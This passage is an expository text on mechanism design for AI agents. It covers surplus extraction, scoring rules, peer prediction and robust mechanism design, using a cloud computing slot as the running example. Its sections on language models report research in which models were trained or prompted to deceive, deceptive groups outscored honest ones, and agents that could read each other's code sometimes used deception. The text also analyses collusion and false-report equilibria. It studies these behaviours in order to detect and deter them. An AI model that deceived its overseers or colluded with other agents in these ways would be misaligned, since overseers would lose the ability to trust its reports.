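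Disclosure can fail, however, when the evidence that proves a claim also reveals something that can be used against the party disclosing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also learn where the army is vulnerable, and the rival could attack there. The country therefore refuses, and war follows if its army is strong and the rival thought this unlikely. A firm's agent has a similar problem if the records that prove its job is urgent also show the most the firm can pay.

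DiGiovanni and Clifton solve the problem with conditional disclosure. Each agent submits a device that reads the others' devices, then determines what to reveal and what to do. In the trade between buyer and seller, both could submit a device that checks whether the other device is identical. If it is, the device reveals its agent's true value or cost and trades at the price halfway between the two whenever the value exceeds the cost. Otherwise it reveals nothing and does not trade. Neither agent can misstate its value or cost, because disclosure is verifiable, and an agent that submits any other device gets nothing. The two agents obtain the full gain of 1/6, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved impossible for mechanisms that rely on unverified reports.

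Their general theorem is that equilibria of this kind can achieve every feasible payoff that gives each type at least what it could secure while the others punish it. Incentive compatibility is no longer required. The agents must be able to hide their types from a deviator, since the punishment may work only if the deviator is uncertain whom it faces. A device that always reveals its type would therefore leave its owner open to exploitation.

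A device that works only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ in one line of code would fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton, building on work by Caspar Oesterheld, also construct programs that respond to what the other program does, and ensure that the programs eventually stop examining each other. The resulting equilibrium is only approximate.

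DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities and present the theorem as an upper limit on cooperation without a mediator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. *Conditional Recall* adds that an agent may be unable to inspect all of another's code, and that the owner may change the code afterward. Inspection is even harder with language models, because an agent cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of parameters. A provider could hold both programs and run them in a sealed environment, but the agents would then have to trust the provider.

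Letting agents examine each other can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work showing that agents able to simulate each other by giving up some payoff can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can make them worse off by enabling new threats. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents played games where they could read each other's code, and some cooperated while others used deception.

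## Paying agents according to what they report about each other

The payment formula in the last section assumed that the agents' values are unrelated. But in the running table the two firms' jobs match on 80 per cent of nights, so a high agent thinks its rival is high with probability 0.8, and a low agent thinks so with probability 0.2. An agent that reports "high" is therefore also forecasting the other agent's value. The provider can compare that forecast with the other agent's report and base payments on the result.

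### A fee set by the other agent's report

In a second-price auction, the price is 10 if both agents are high and 4 otherwise, so the provider earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 a night on average. The winning firm values the hour at 10 on 60 per cent of nights and at 4 on the rest, or 7.6 on average, and high agents keep the difference between this value and the price. A high agent gains 6 when its rival is low, which it expects to happen one time in five, so its expected gain is 1.2. A low agent gains nothing.

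Now the provider adds a fee for taking part. Each agent pays 1.6 if the other reports high and receives 0.4 if the other reports low. A high agent expects to pay 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is all it gains from the auction. A low agent expects to pay 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Neither type expects to lose by taking part, and the provider earns the full 7.6, as much as it would if it knew both values.

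Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, because an agent's own report does not affect its fee. The provider finds the two amounts by solving two equations, one for each type. If x is the fee when the other agent reports high and y is the fee when it reports low, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.

After the fee, agent 1's gain on a particular night, averaged over any coin toss, is as follows:

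| | Agent 2 is high | Agent 2 is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is high** | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| **Agent 1 is low** | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The mechanism thus satisfies the participation constraint at the interim stage but not ex post. A low agent with a high rival pays 1.6 and gets no computing time.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can do this. The conditions differ for dominant strategies and Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but both depend on whether the seller can construct suitable lotteries, like the fee above. According to Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, later results of the same kind cover taxation, regulation, public goods and bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about one buyer and one seller does not apply here, because it assumes that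 the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent.

Many economists found these results uncomfortable. If a seller can take all the gains from trade, private information is worth nothing to the people who have it, which contradicts ordinary experience. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny wrote in 1992 that the results cast doubt on mechanism design as a model of real institutions.

### Which beliefs allow full extraction

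If an agent has only two types, their beliefs just need to differ. If it has more, each type's belief must not be a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls this condition convex independence and notes that typical beliefs satisfy it when the number of types is finite.

To see what goes wrong without it, suppose agent 1 sometimes has a job worth 4 and thinks its rival is equally likely to be high or low. Its belief is halfway between those of the other two types, so its expected fee is halfway between theirs, at 0.6. Since it gains nothing from the auction, it would refuse to take part. If the provider lowers the fee to keep this agent in, high agents keep part of their gain.

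In Neeman's simpler version of the mechanism, the provider offers each agent a choice of two lotteries. The "high" lottery pays an agent 1 if the other agent reports high and costs it 4 if the other reports low. A high agent expects to break even on it, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, while a low agent expects to lose 3. The "low" lottery is the reverse. Each agent chooses the lottery that suits its belief, and the provider can infer from the choice what the hour is worth to the agent's firm. The provider then sells the hour to the agent with the higher value, at a price equal to that value. A high agent that posed as low could expect to gain 0.6 from the lower price but would expect to lose 3 on the lottery.

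The geometry is the same as in Samet's proof about bets, where a flat boundary between two sets of beliefs gave the terms of a bet. Here the boundary separates one type's belief from the beliefs of all the other types. When there are infinitely many types, the provider may be unable to take all of the agents' surplus, but McAfee and Reny found a condition under which it can come as close as it likes. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that the provider can then do this with a finite menu of contracts, leaving each agent with no more than any small amount it chooses.

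### Scoring rules

The lotteries above work only for the beliefs they were built for, whereas a scoring rule rewards an honest forecast whatever the forecaster believes.

Paying an agent the probability it gave to what actually happened encourages exaggeration. Suppose a high agent believes with probability 0.8 that its rival will report high. If it states probability q, its expected payment is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, so it does best to state q = 1.

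The quadratic scoring rule corrects this by charging for confidence. If the agent states probabilities q₁, q₂, … and outcome k occurs, its score is

2qₖ − (q₁² + q₂² + …).

Suppose its true probabilities are p₁, p₂, …. Its expected score is then

(p₁² + p₂² + …) − [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …].

The first bracket does not depend on what the agent states. The second is the squared distance between its true and stated beliefs, so the agent's expected payment is highest when it reports honestly and falls as that distance grows. The payment rule is therefore a proper scoring rule.

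In the slot example, a high agent that states its true belief scores 0.92 if its rival reports high and −0.28 if the rival reports low, so its expected score is 0.68. If it states a low agent's belief instead, its expected score is −0.04. The difference of 0.72 is the squared distance between the two beliefs, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, pays the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome.

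### Peer rewards for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues use the quadratic rule to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. The designer begins with a plan that assigns actions to every combination of types. Each agent reports a type, and the designer looks up the belief about the other agents that goes with it. The agent's reward has two parts:

- a score for that belief, judged against the types the other agents report and multiplied by a number Λ that the designer chooses
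- a deduction equal to the payoff that the reported type would get from the actions taken.

An agent that departs from the plan, or reports a type the designer considers impossible, gets minus infinity.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty and obedience then form an equilibrium for any plan the agents can carry out, provided that Λ is large enough and no two types of the same agent hold the same belief about the others' types. The result doesn't require a common prior or any limits on which types an agent can claim to be.

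When an agent expects the others to be honest, being honest and obedient leaves it with only the score, because the deduction cancels its own payoff. Disobedience carries an infinite penalty, so the agent can only deviate by claiming another type on the list and following that type's instructions. The deduction then cancels the wrong payoff, which may benefit the agent by at most a finite amount M, but its expected score falls by Λ times the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. Let δ be the smallest such squared distance between any two types of the same agent. The agent gains at most M by lying and loses at least Λδ, so lying cannot leave it better off if Λ is at least M/δ.

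This requires weaker conditions on beliefs than full extraction does. An agent whose belief is an average of two other types' beliefs still loses by misstating it, so a score can separate it from them. Cremer and McLean's seller needs convex independence because it also has to take back everything the agents gain.

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state of nature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1 both agents have type H. In state 0 one of them, chosen at random, has type H and the other has type L. The human wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. An H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain that the other is H. The quadratic rule gives these scores:

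| | The other agent reports H | The other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **An agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 from reporting truthfully and 1/3 from claiming to be L. An L agent expects 1 from reporting truthfully and 7/9 from claiming to be H. Either type therefore expects to lose 2/9 by lying. The designer can tell the agents to take action 1 only when both report H, and the human gets the right actions every time.

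### An equilibrium of false reports

Honesty is not the only equilibrium of this example. The calculation below uses only the four scores from Bergemann and colleagues' paper, but the calculation itself is not in the paper.

Suppose agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H, whatever their types. Agent 1 gets 1, and would get 7/9 if it reported H. Agent 2 gets 1/9, and would get −1 if it reported L. Neither can gain by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium. The designer always sees one L and so orders action 0, which is wrong in state 1. The human gets the right actions half the time, the same as if no one had asked the agents anything.

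Agent 1 also has a reason to prefer this equilibrium, since its average score is 1 instead of the 2/3 it would get if both agents were honest. Agent 2's average falls from 2/3 to 1/9. Raising Λ does not help, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the honest equilibrium exists.

A worse problem in the slot example is that both agents can score higher by ignoring their types. If the provider pays quadratic scores and both agents report "high" every night, each always scores 0.92, while honest agents average 0.68. Neither agent can gain by being the first to report honestly again.

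### Scoring one model's answers with another's

Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people for answers nobody can check, such as opinions about a product. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described one in 2005 that rewards an answer for helping to predict what other people answer, on the assumption that honest answers to the same question are related.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer the expert saw is the source, the one whose answer it predicted is the target, and the source's score is

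log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source's payment thus rises with how much its answer improves the expert's prediction. Each participant takes both roles in turn. In practice, the researchers show the expert a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, then compute the probability the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that the designer in their own mechanism must already know what each type believes about the others, whereas Qiu and colleagues get the probabilities from the expert. But Bergemann and colleagues can also use their scores to learn what an agent can do and what it wants, and to control its actions.

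Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the participants and the expert share a prior. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. Subtracting the second logarithm removes the reward for always saying "high". Honest agents in the slot example would average 0.19. If both always said "high", an expert that knew this would give "high" a probability of 1 before seeing any answer, so the source could not improve the prediction and would score 0.

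This protection depends on the expert knowing how the participants behave. If the expert kept using the original table, it would raise its probability of "high" from 0.5 to 0.8 every night, and each agent would score log 1.6, or 0.47. Even an expert that knows the participants' strategies cannot stop them from swapping "high" and "low" in all their answers. The swapped answers would contain the same information as honest ones and earn the same scores.

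A second theorem does not assume a shared prior. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if participants and experts come from one varied population and both groups are large enough. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of up to 2.7, and priors can differ by the same factor. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Part of the proof suggests that the number should be even larger. The main experiments used far fewer, so this guarantee does not cover their results.

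### Tests on language models

The training experiment comes closest to testing the incentive. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to repair it with peer prediction. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. A single expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers without using the correct ones. The researchers then made 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair.

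This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than the usual alternative of having a model grade each answer directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

In other tests, prompts told some participants to be honest and others to give false but convincing answers. When one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models used. These tests measure whether the scores can detect deception, but they do not show that a model would choose honesty to earn a higher score.

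Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction detects deception better as the participants become larger relative to the expert, and that it works even when they are more than 100 times as large. Direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. They explain the peer prediction trend by comparing the expert to a juror, who relies more on witnesses when less able to work out the case alone. An honest witness then helps the juror more, and a dishonest one does more damage. The same trend appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people.

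The pairwise comparisons fit this account less well. The highest success rate, 80.6 per cent, came from an expert with 7 billion parameters judging participants with 1.5 billion. Averaged over all participants, that expert picked the honest copy 74 per cent of the time, and one with 360 million parameters did so 70 per cent of the time. Size alone therefore does not determine how well an expert performs.

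Peer prediction is also worse at identifying correct answers than at identifying honest ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model in charge, direct grades correlated with correctness at 0.24 and peer scores at −0.16. The best peer result was 0.19, with an expert of half a billion parameters. These figures are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across whole subjects, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. A provider should therefore test the method on questions with known answers from the same subject before relying on the scores.

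### Large rewards and reluctant agents

The more similar the types' beliefs are, the larger the payments must be. Suppose the firms' jobs match on 51 per cent of nights instead of 80. To take everything from high agents, the provider must charge each agent about 75 when the other reports high and pay it about 72 when the other reports low, even though the hour is worth at most 10. Peer rewards must also grow as beliefs become more similar. If an agent can gain at most 6 by lying, Λ must be at least 8.3 when the two types' beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, and at least 7,500 when they are 0.51 and 0.49.

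Bergemann and colleagues reply that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited, because a reward may be just a number used in training. This is a good reply for a developer that trains the agents itself, but it doesn't help the cloud provider, whose bidders act for other firms and care about money.

These payments also expose agents to risk. With the original fee, a high agent loses 1.6 on four nights out of five and gains 6.4 on the fifth. It breaks even on average, so it will stay out if its firm dislikes risk at all. According to Neeman, Jacques Robert showed that if agents are averse to risk or cannot pay more than a certain amount, the seller's profit under any given auction rules changes only gradually as the prior changes. Since agents with unrelated values keep some gain, agents with almost unrelated values must keep some too.

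A firm that bids every night can average its losses over many auctions, so risk is a weaker objection when the fees are small and the bidders return often. The provider can also lower the fee a little so that both types expect a small profit. Neither remedy helps much when the fee is 75.

The provider also has to know the agents' beliefs to set the fees. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a moderate number of samples from the distribution of values can replace exact knowledge of that distribution. But samples, like counts of past nights, do not show what the agents believe.

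### Collusion and influence

If two high agents both report low in the second-price auction with the fee, each gains 3.4 on average instead of losing 1.6. But either could gain 6.4 by breaking the agreement and reporting high, so they need some way to enforce it. With the choice of lotteries, agents can collude without enforcement. When both always report low, a high agent gains 4 each night, 3 on average from the cheap hour and 1 from the lottery. If it reported high instead, it would pay the full value of the hour and lose 4 on the lottery. A low agent also does best by reporting low, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. The provider is left with 2 a night. Neeman notes that the lottery version is more open to collusion because choosing the right lottery is not a dominant strategy. A provider that suspects collusion should therefore prefer the fee.

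Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that full extraction fails when agents can form coalitions and their types are almost independent. The payments in that case are large and depend heavily on what other agents report, so the agents have much to gain by coordinating.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, but the researchers also tested groups of deceivers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. The researchers then tested whether a given participant would have scored more by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed as they were. With the small expert,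 honesty scored better overall in every group. This comparison is the relevant one for equilibrium, while the comparison between participants matters when the scores are used to rank models.

An agent may also influence the report that determines its score, perhaps because the other agent reads its message before answering. In the example with types H and L, lying would raise an H agent's expected score if claiming to be L increased the probability that the other agent reports H by more than 1/9.

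*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies this problem for AI advisers whose reports are also meant to affect a decision. It recommends paying each adviser according to an assessment made without that adviser's report. If the report can still shift the assessment's probabilities by up to ε, and a different assessment can change the payment by up to L, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2Lε. Larger stakes cannot solve this, because they increase the gain from manipulation in the same proportion. The provider's simplest precaution is to keep every report sealed until all have arrived. The paper treats collusion between advisers as a further problem and does not claim that separating the assessment prevents it.

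### Types with the same beliefs and different values

The fee for the computing slot works because an agent's belief reveals its value. Neeman showed that full extraction always depends on this. In the earlier table with reruns, agent 1 with a rerun has a high agent's value but a low agent's belief. It expects to gain 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 in a second-price auction, and its expected fee is zero because it shares the low agent's belief. If the provider raises this fee, the low agent leaves. If the provider instead refuses to sell cheaply to any agent with this belief, some hours go unused or to the wrong firm.

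Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, give a short general proof. If two types have the same belief but different values, the type with the higher value can copy the other's report and expect to win as often and pay as much. Since it values winning more, it must expect a positive gain whenever the other type breaks even and sometimes wins.

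Peer rewards fail for the same reason. An agent with a rerun gets the same expected score if it reports low, but the reward then deducts only 4 for an hour worth 10, so the agent keeps the difference of 6 whenever it wins. The provider can still use scores to learn agents' beliefs, but it needs the ordinary incentive constraints to separate types that share a belief.

The consequences can be severe when many agents decide whether to pay for something they will all use, such as a shared security service. Neeman considers a public good whose cost grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, and assumes that an agent with any given belief might value the good at zero. As the number of agents grows, most of them have almost no effect on whether the group buys the good, so they can claim not to want it and avoid paying. The probability of providing the good therefore approaches zero under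 any voluntary mechanism without outside funds, even if the good is worth far more than it costs.

Researchers disagree about how often beliefs reveal values. Heifetz and Neeman argue that a designer who thinks either of two priors possible should also allow for a mixture of them. Beliefs reveal values under a mixture only if they do so under both priors, so priors that permit full extraction are rare. *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without mixtures, as long as the number of types is not fixed in advance. But Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, find that priors permitting full extraction are typical in a topological sense, which implies that there is one arbitrarily close to any prior. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* gets a comparable result for beliefs that agents derive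 by conditioning on what they know.

These results use different definitions of "typical", and the provider does not draw its model at random under any of them. Being close to a prior with the right property is also of little practical use. If an agent with a rerun gave its rival a 0.21 probability of being high and a low agent gave it 0.20, the two beliefs would differ, but the provider would have to set Λ at 30,000 to separate them using the general bound.

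One reason to expect an AI agent's types to share the same beliefs is that the agent learns its value from its principal's instructions, but its view of other firms may come mainly from training and public data. Its beliefs about its rival will differ between urgent and routine nights only if it treats its own instructions as evidence about the rival. Otherwise all its types hold the same belief, and the provider cannot tell them apart with any fee or score based on the other agent's report. The provider can check for this when it questions copies of the agent to estimate the prior.

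## Checking whether the mechanism survives wrong assumptions about beliefs

The provider estimates the agents' beliefs by questioning copies of them, and the estimate may be wrong. In the second-price auction with a fee, each agent pays 1.6 if its rival reports high and receives 0.4 if its rival reports low. The provider calculated these amounts for agents that believe they share their rival's type with probability exactly 0.8.

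### A small error in the first belief

Suppose each agent actually puts this probability at 0.7. A low agent gains nothing from the auction and expects to pay 0.3 × 1.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays away. At 0.9, a high agent expects to gain 0.6 from the auction and to pay 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.4, so it stays away too. The agents' expected gains, if they think their rival will take part, are as follows:

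| Probability of sharing the rival's type | High agent | Low agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

If low agents stay away, the hour goes unused on the 40 per cent of nights when neither firm has an urgent job. If high agents stay away, urgent jobs don't get the hour. There is no safety margin, since at 0.79 a low agent already expects to lose 0.02. Agents that take part still report truthfully.

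The second-price auction without the fee passes both tests. A high agent expects to gain 1.8 if its belief is 0.7 and 0.6 if its belief is 0.9, and a low agent breaks even. An honest agent never pays more than the hour is worth to it, so no belief could make it expect a loss.

The provider could also make the fee smaller. To attract both types at every belief between 0.7 and 0.9, it would have to cut the charge to 0.7 and the payment to 0.3. Its average revenue would fall from 7.6 to 6.8, which is only 0.4 more than it earns with no fee.

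Peer scores tolerate more error in the assumed beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, a high agent whose true belief is 0.7 still expects a better score from reporting high, because 0.7 is closer to the listed belief of 0.8 than to 0.2. But its expected advantage from honesty falls from 0.72 to 0.48, so to deter a misreport that gains 6, the provider must raise the multiplier Λ from 8.3 to 12.5. If the agent's belief is below 0.5, it expects a better score from reporting low, and no multiplier will help. Bergemann and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their result might motivate more robust mechanisms, which depend less on the details of higher-order beliefs.

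### The electronic mail game

A provider can ask about first-order beliefs, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that behaviour can also depend on beliefs of such a high order that nobody would think to ask about them.

Suppose two agents will exchange data tomorrow in either an old or a new format. The new format is broken with probability 0.51. In that case both agents gain 2 if they use the old format, and an agent that uses the new one loses 4. If the new format works, both gain 2 by using it together, an agent that uses it alone loses 4, and an agent that uses the old format gets nothing. (These probabilities and payoffs follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.)

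Only agent 1 learns whether the new format works. If it does, agent 1's system automatically sends a message, agent 2's system confirms it, agent 1's system confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of going missing, which ends the exchange. An agent sees only how many messages its own system has sent, and this number is its type. With ε = 0.01, the reasoning goes as follows:

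1. If agent 1's system sent nothing, the new format is broken, and agent 1 uses the old one.
2. If agent 2's system sent nothing, either the format is broken or the first message went missing. The probability that it is broken is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or 0.99, so agent 2 uses the old format.
3. If agent 1's system sent one message and got no reply, either the message went missing, with probability ε, or the reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that agent 1's own message went missing is ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), or 0.503. In that case agent 2 uses the old format, by step 2. The new format therefore gives agent 1 at most 2 × 0.497 − 4 × 0.503, or about −1, and agent 1 uses the old one.
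4. If agent 2's system sent one message and heard nothing more, agent 2 is in the same position with respect to step 3, and it also uses the old format.

The argument holds for any number of messages, because 1/(2 − ε) is above one half however small ε is. An exchange lasts 100 messages on average. By then both agents know that the new format works, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of orders, but they still use the old format. If it were common knowledge that the new format worked, they could both use it and gain 2.

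The result depends on the payoffs. If an agent lost only 1 by being the only one to use the new format, agent 1 would expect to gain about 0.5 from using it in step 3, provided that agent 2 would also use it after sending a confirmation, and the argument would stop at that step.

The automatic confirmations also contribute to the problem. If the system allows only one message, there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 uses the new format whenever it works and agent 2 uses it whenever the message arrives. Agent 1's expected payoff from using the new format is then 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94. Protocol designers should therefore be wary of letting AI agents acknowledge each other's acknowledgements indefinitely.

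### How far the problem extends

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) extended this reasoning to games in general. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, it is the only rationalizable action for some other type with almost the same beliefs. This holds however many orders of belief we compare.

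They illustrate the result with two players who must each decide whether to attack. An attacker gets 0.4 if both attack and −0.6 if the other does not, and a player who holds back gets 0. The players exchange automatic messages as before, but half of all messages go missing, so the last player to send one thinks it went missing with probability 2/3. If the chain starts from the possibility that attacking is always worse than holding back, each type expects at most 0.4 − 2/3 = −0.27 from attacking, so nobody attacks. If it starts from the possibility that attacking is always better, each type expects at least 0.4 − 1/3 = 0.07, so everybody attacks. After many messages, the players in the two cases have the same beliefs up to a high order but act in opposite ways.

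The general proof starts with types that are each certain one action is best whatever the others do, so their behaviour is known. Weinstein and Yildiz then construct a type whose beliefs about these types match the forecast that justified their target action. That action is the new type's only best reply. They repeat this step at higher and higher orders of belief.

The only predictions that remain valid under small errors in beliefs are therefore those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. Choosing one equilibrium over another gives no further reliable predictions. In the first-price slot auction, the provider could count only on revenue between 0 and 8, the full rationalizable range.

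This conclusion requires a richness condition: every action must be strictly better than all others in some possible state, whatever the other players do. The slot auction does not meet this condition if everyone knows that payoffs equal value minus price, because any two losing bids then give the same payoff. The auction could meet the condition if agents might have orders to bid a fixed amount regardless of circumstances, which is easier to imagine of software than of people. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers the condition needlessly demanding in many settings, but shows that part of the result holds without it. An action can still be singled out if it is the only rationalizable one for some belief hierarchy and is justified by a forecast in which the other players also take only such actions.

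A second objection is that real agents may not hold the beliefs that the proof requires. In the example, the players attach a prior probability of only 1/2 to the payoff of 0.4, which the simple model treats as certain. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that the two models are far apart if there is a real ex ante stage, but they are concerned with situations that have none. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris took the ex ante view in 1997, and on their approach a nearby model can single out holding back but not attacking. Bidding software often does have an ex ante stage, so a provider with good records can dismiss many of the troublesome chains, if the agents' beliefs also reflect those records.

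Limits on reasoning also weaken the result. Heifetz and Kets show that, in a class of models where players may not reason to unlimited depth, every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is robust if it is strict, meaning that every type would do worse by changing its action. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* reports that in one well-known family of coordination games, even an extremely remote suspicion that somebody reasons to finite depth is enough to keep several actions rationalizable. Neither result protects the slot auction's two equilibria, which are not strict because in each one some type has another bid that does equally well.

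When a designer is unsure about only one or two features of a game, more predictions remain valid. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, considers two players who are unsure whether one can see the other's move before choosing. Whatever the details of this uncertainty, the designer can safely predict that each player will take either the action it would choose if it could visibly commit first, or its best reply to the action the other player would choose if that player could visibly commit first.

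### Wilson's critique and a larger type space

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory is good at analysing trading rules, which traders all know, but weak when theorists assume that one trader's estimate of another's preferences is common knowledge too. He expected the theory to progress by assuming less and less common knowledge. Bergemann and Morris (2012) start from this argument in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. They note that practitioners often chose simple mechanisms that were inferior in theory, because the supposedly optimal ones depended on details that no designer would know.

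They blamed the description of the problem. If the best mechanism on paper is too sensitive to use, the model probably assumes the designer knows too much. In Harsanyi's framework, the designer can correct this by using a larger type space, which assumes less common knowledge, and then check whether simple rules are best.

Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), ask when a designer can achieve a goal on every type space, that is, whatever the agents believe about one another. In what they call separable environments, this is possible exactly when an ex post incentive compatible mechanism achieves the goal. There are two main examples:

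- The designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of payoff types.
- Payoffs are linear in money, and the designer can set payments without restriction.

When there is a single desired outcome, a mechanism that works whatever the agents believe must work for a high agent that is certain its rival is low. This agent's expected payoff is its payoff against a low rival, so truthful reporting must be best against a low rival. The same argument applies to every other belief held with certainty, so truthful reporting must be best at every combination of payoff types. Conversely, if truthful reporting is best at every combination, it is best on any average over them, and therefore under any beliefs.

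The theorem shows that, in separable environments, letting the designer use a different mechanism for each type space and ask the agents about their beliefs does not expand the set of achievable goals. The working-paper version of *Robust Mechanism Design* adds that, when each agent's payoff depends only on its own payoff type, ex post implementation is equivalent to implementation in dominant strategies.

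### Ex post incentives when agents have useful information about each other's values

The two requirements differ if one agent's information affects what the hour is worth to another. Suppose each agent has run its own tests of the cluster and values the hour at its own test result plus half of the other agent's. If the results are 6 and 4, the hour is worth 8 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. The agent with the higher report wins and pays one and a half times the other's report. If both report truthfully, agent 1 wins, pays 6 and gains 2.

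If the other agent is honest, the winner gains its own result minus the other's. Each agent therefore wants to win exactly when its own result is higher, and reporting truthfully ensures this whatever the results are. But truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. If agent 2 falsely reports 5.5, an honest agent 1 wins and pays 8.25 for an hour worth 8. Ex post incentive compatibility removes the need to know what agents believe about each other's test results, but each agent must still trust the other to be honest.

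### Where the equivalence fails

The equivalence can fail if the designer accepts several outcomes and cannot set payments freely. Bergemann and Morris find that it fails in some settings where payments must balance. A small example without money shows how.

Suppose agent 1 may have a job that can run on machine A or machine B. Agent 1 gains 1 if the job runs on the right machine and loses 1 if it runs on the wrong one. Only agent 2 knows which machine is right, and agent 2 always wants the job to run on A. The provider wants any job to run and does not mind where, but it cannot make payments or choose at random. If agent 1 has no job, it has nothing to gain by claiming one.

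Telling the truth is best for agent 1 at every combination of types only if the job always runs on the right machine. Otherwise, agent 1 would sometimes do better to deny having a job. But if the provider relied on agent 2 to name the right machine, agent 2 would always name A. Therefore, no ex post incentive compatible mechanism completes the job.

The provider can solve the problem by letting agent 1 pick the machine. Whatever agent 1 believes, the machine it thinks more likely to be right gives it an expected payoff of at least 0, so it has no reason to hide the job. This rule works on every type space, although agent 1 will sometimes regret having reported the job. (If the provider could toss a coin, agent 1 would expect exactly 0 whichever machine was right, and an ex post incentive compatible mechanism would exist after all.)

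### What robustness costs

In 2006 Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Benny Moldovanu and William Zame studied agents who each have at least two separate pieces of information and whose values depend on one another's information. They proved that, for typical valuations, the only deterministic choice rules that satisfy ex post incentive compatibility are those that choose the same outcome whatever the agents report.

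The reason is geometric. If an agent's report can switch the outcome between two options, the agent must be indifferent between them, after payments, at the point where the switch occurs. With two-dimensional information, these points form a curve for each agent. The curves must fit together into one boundary between the two outcomes, but for typical valuations they do not.

This result is less damaging for the computing slot because it applies to choices that affect every agent, such as which security standard they will all have to use. Sushil Bikhchandani showed, also in 2006, that useful ex post incentive compatible mechanisms exist for private goods, where an agent cares only about what it gets. A firm that loses the auction for the hour probably does not care how the winner uses it.

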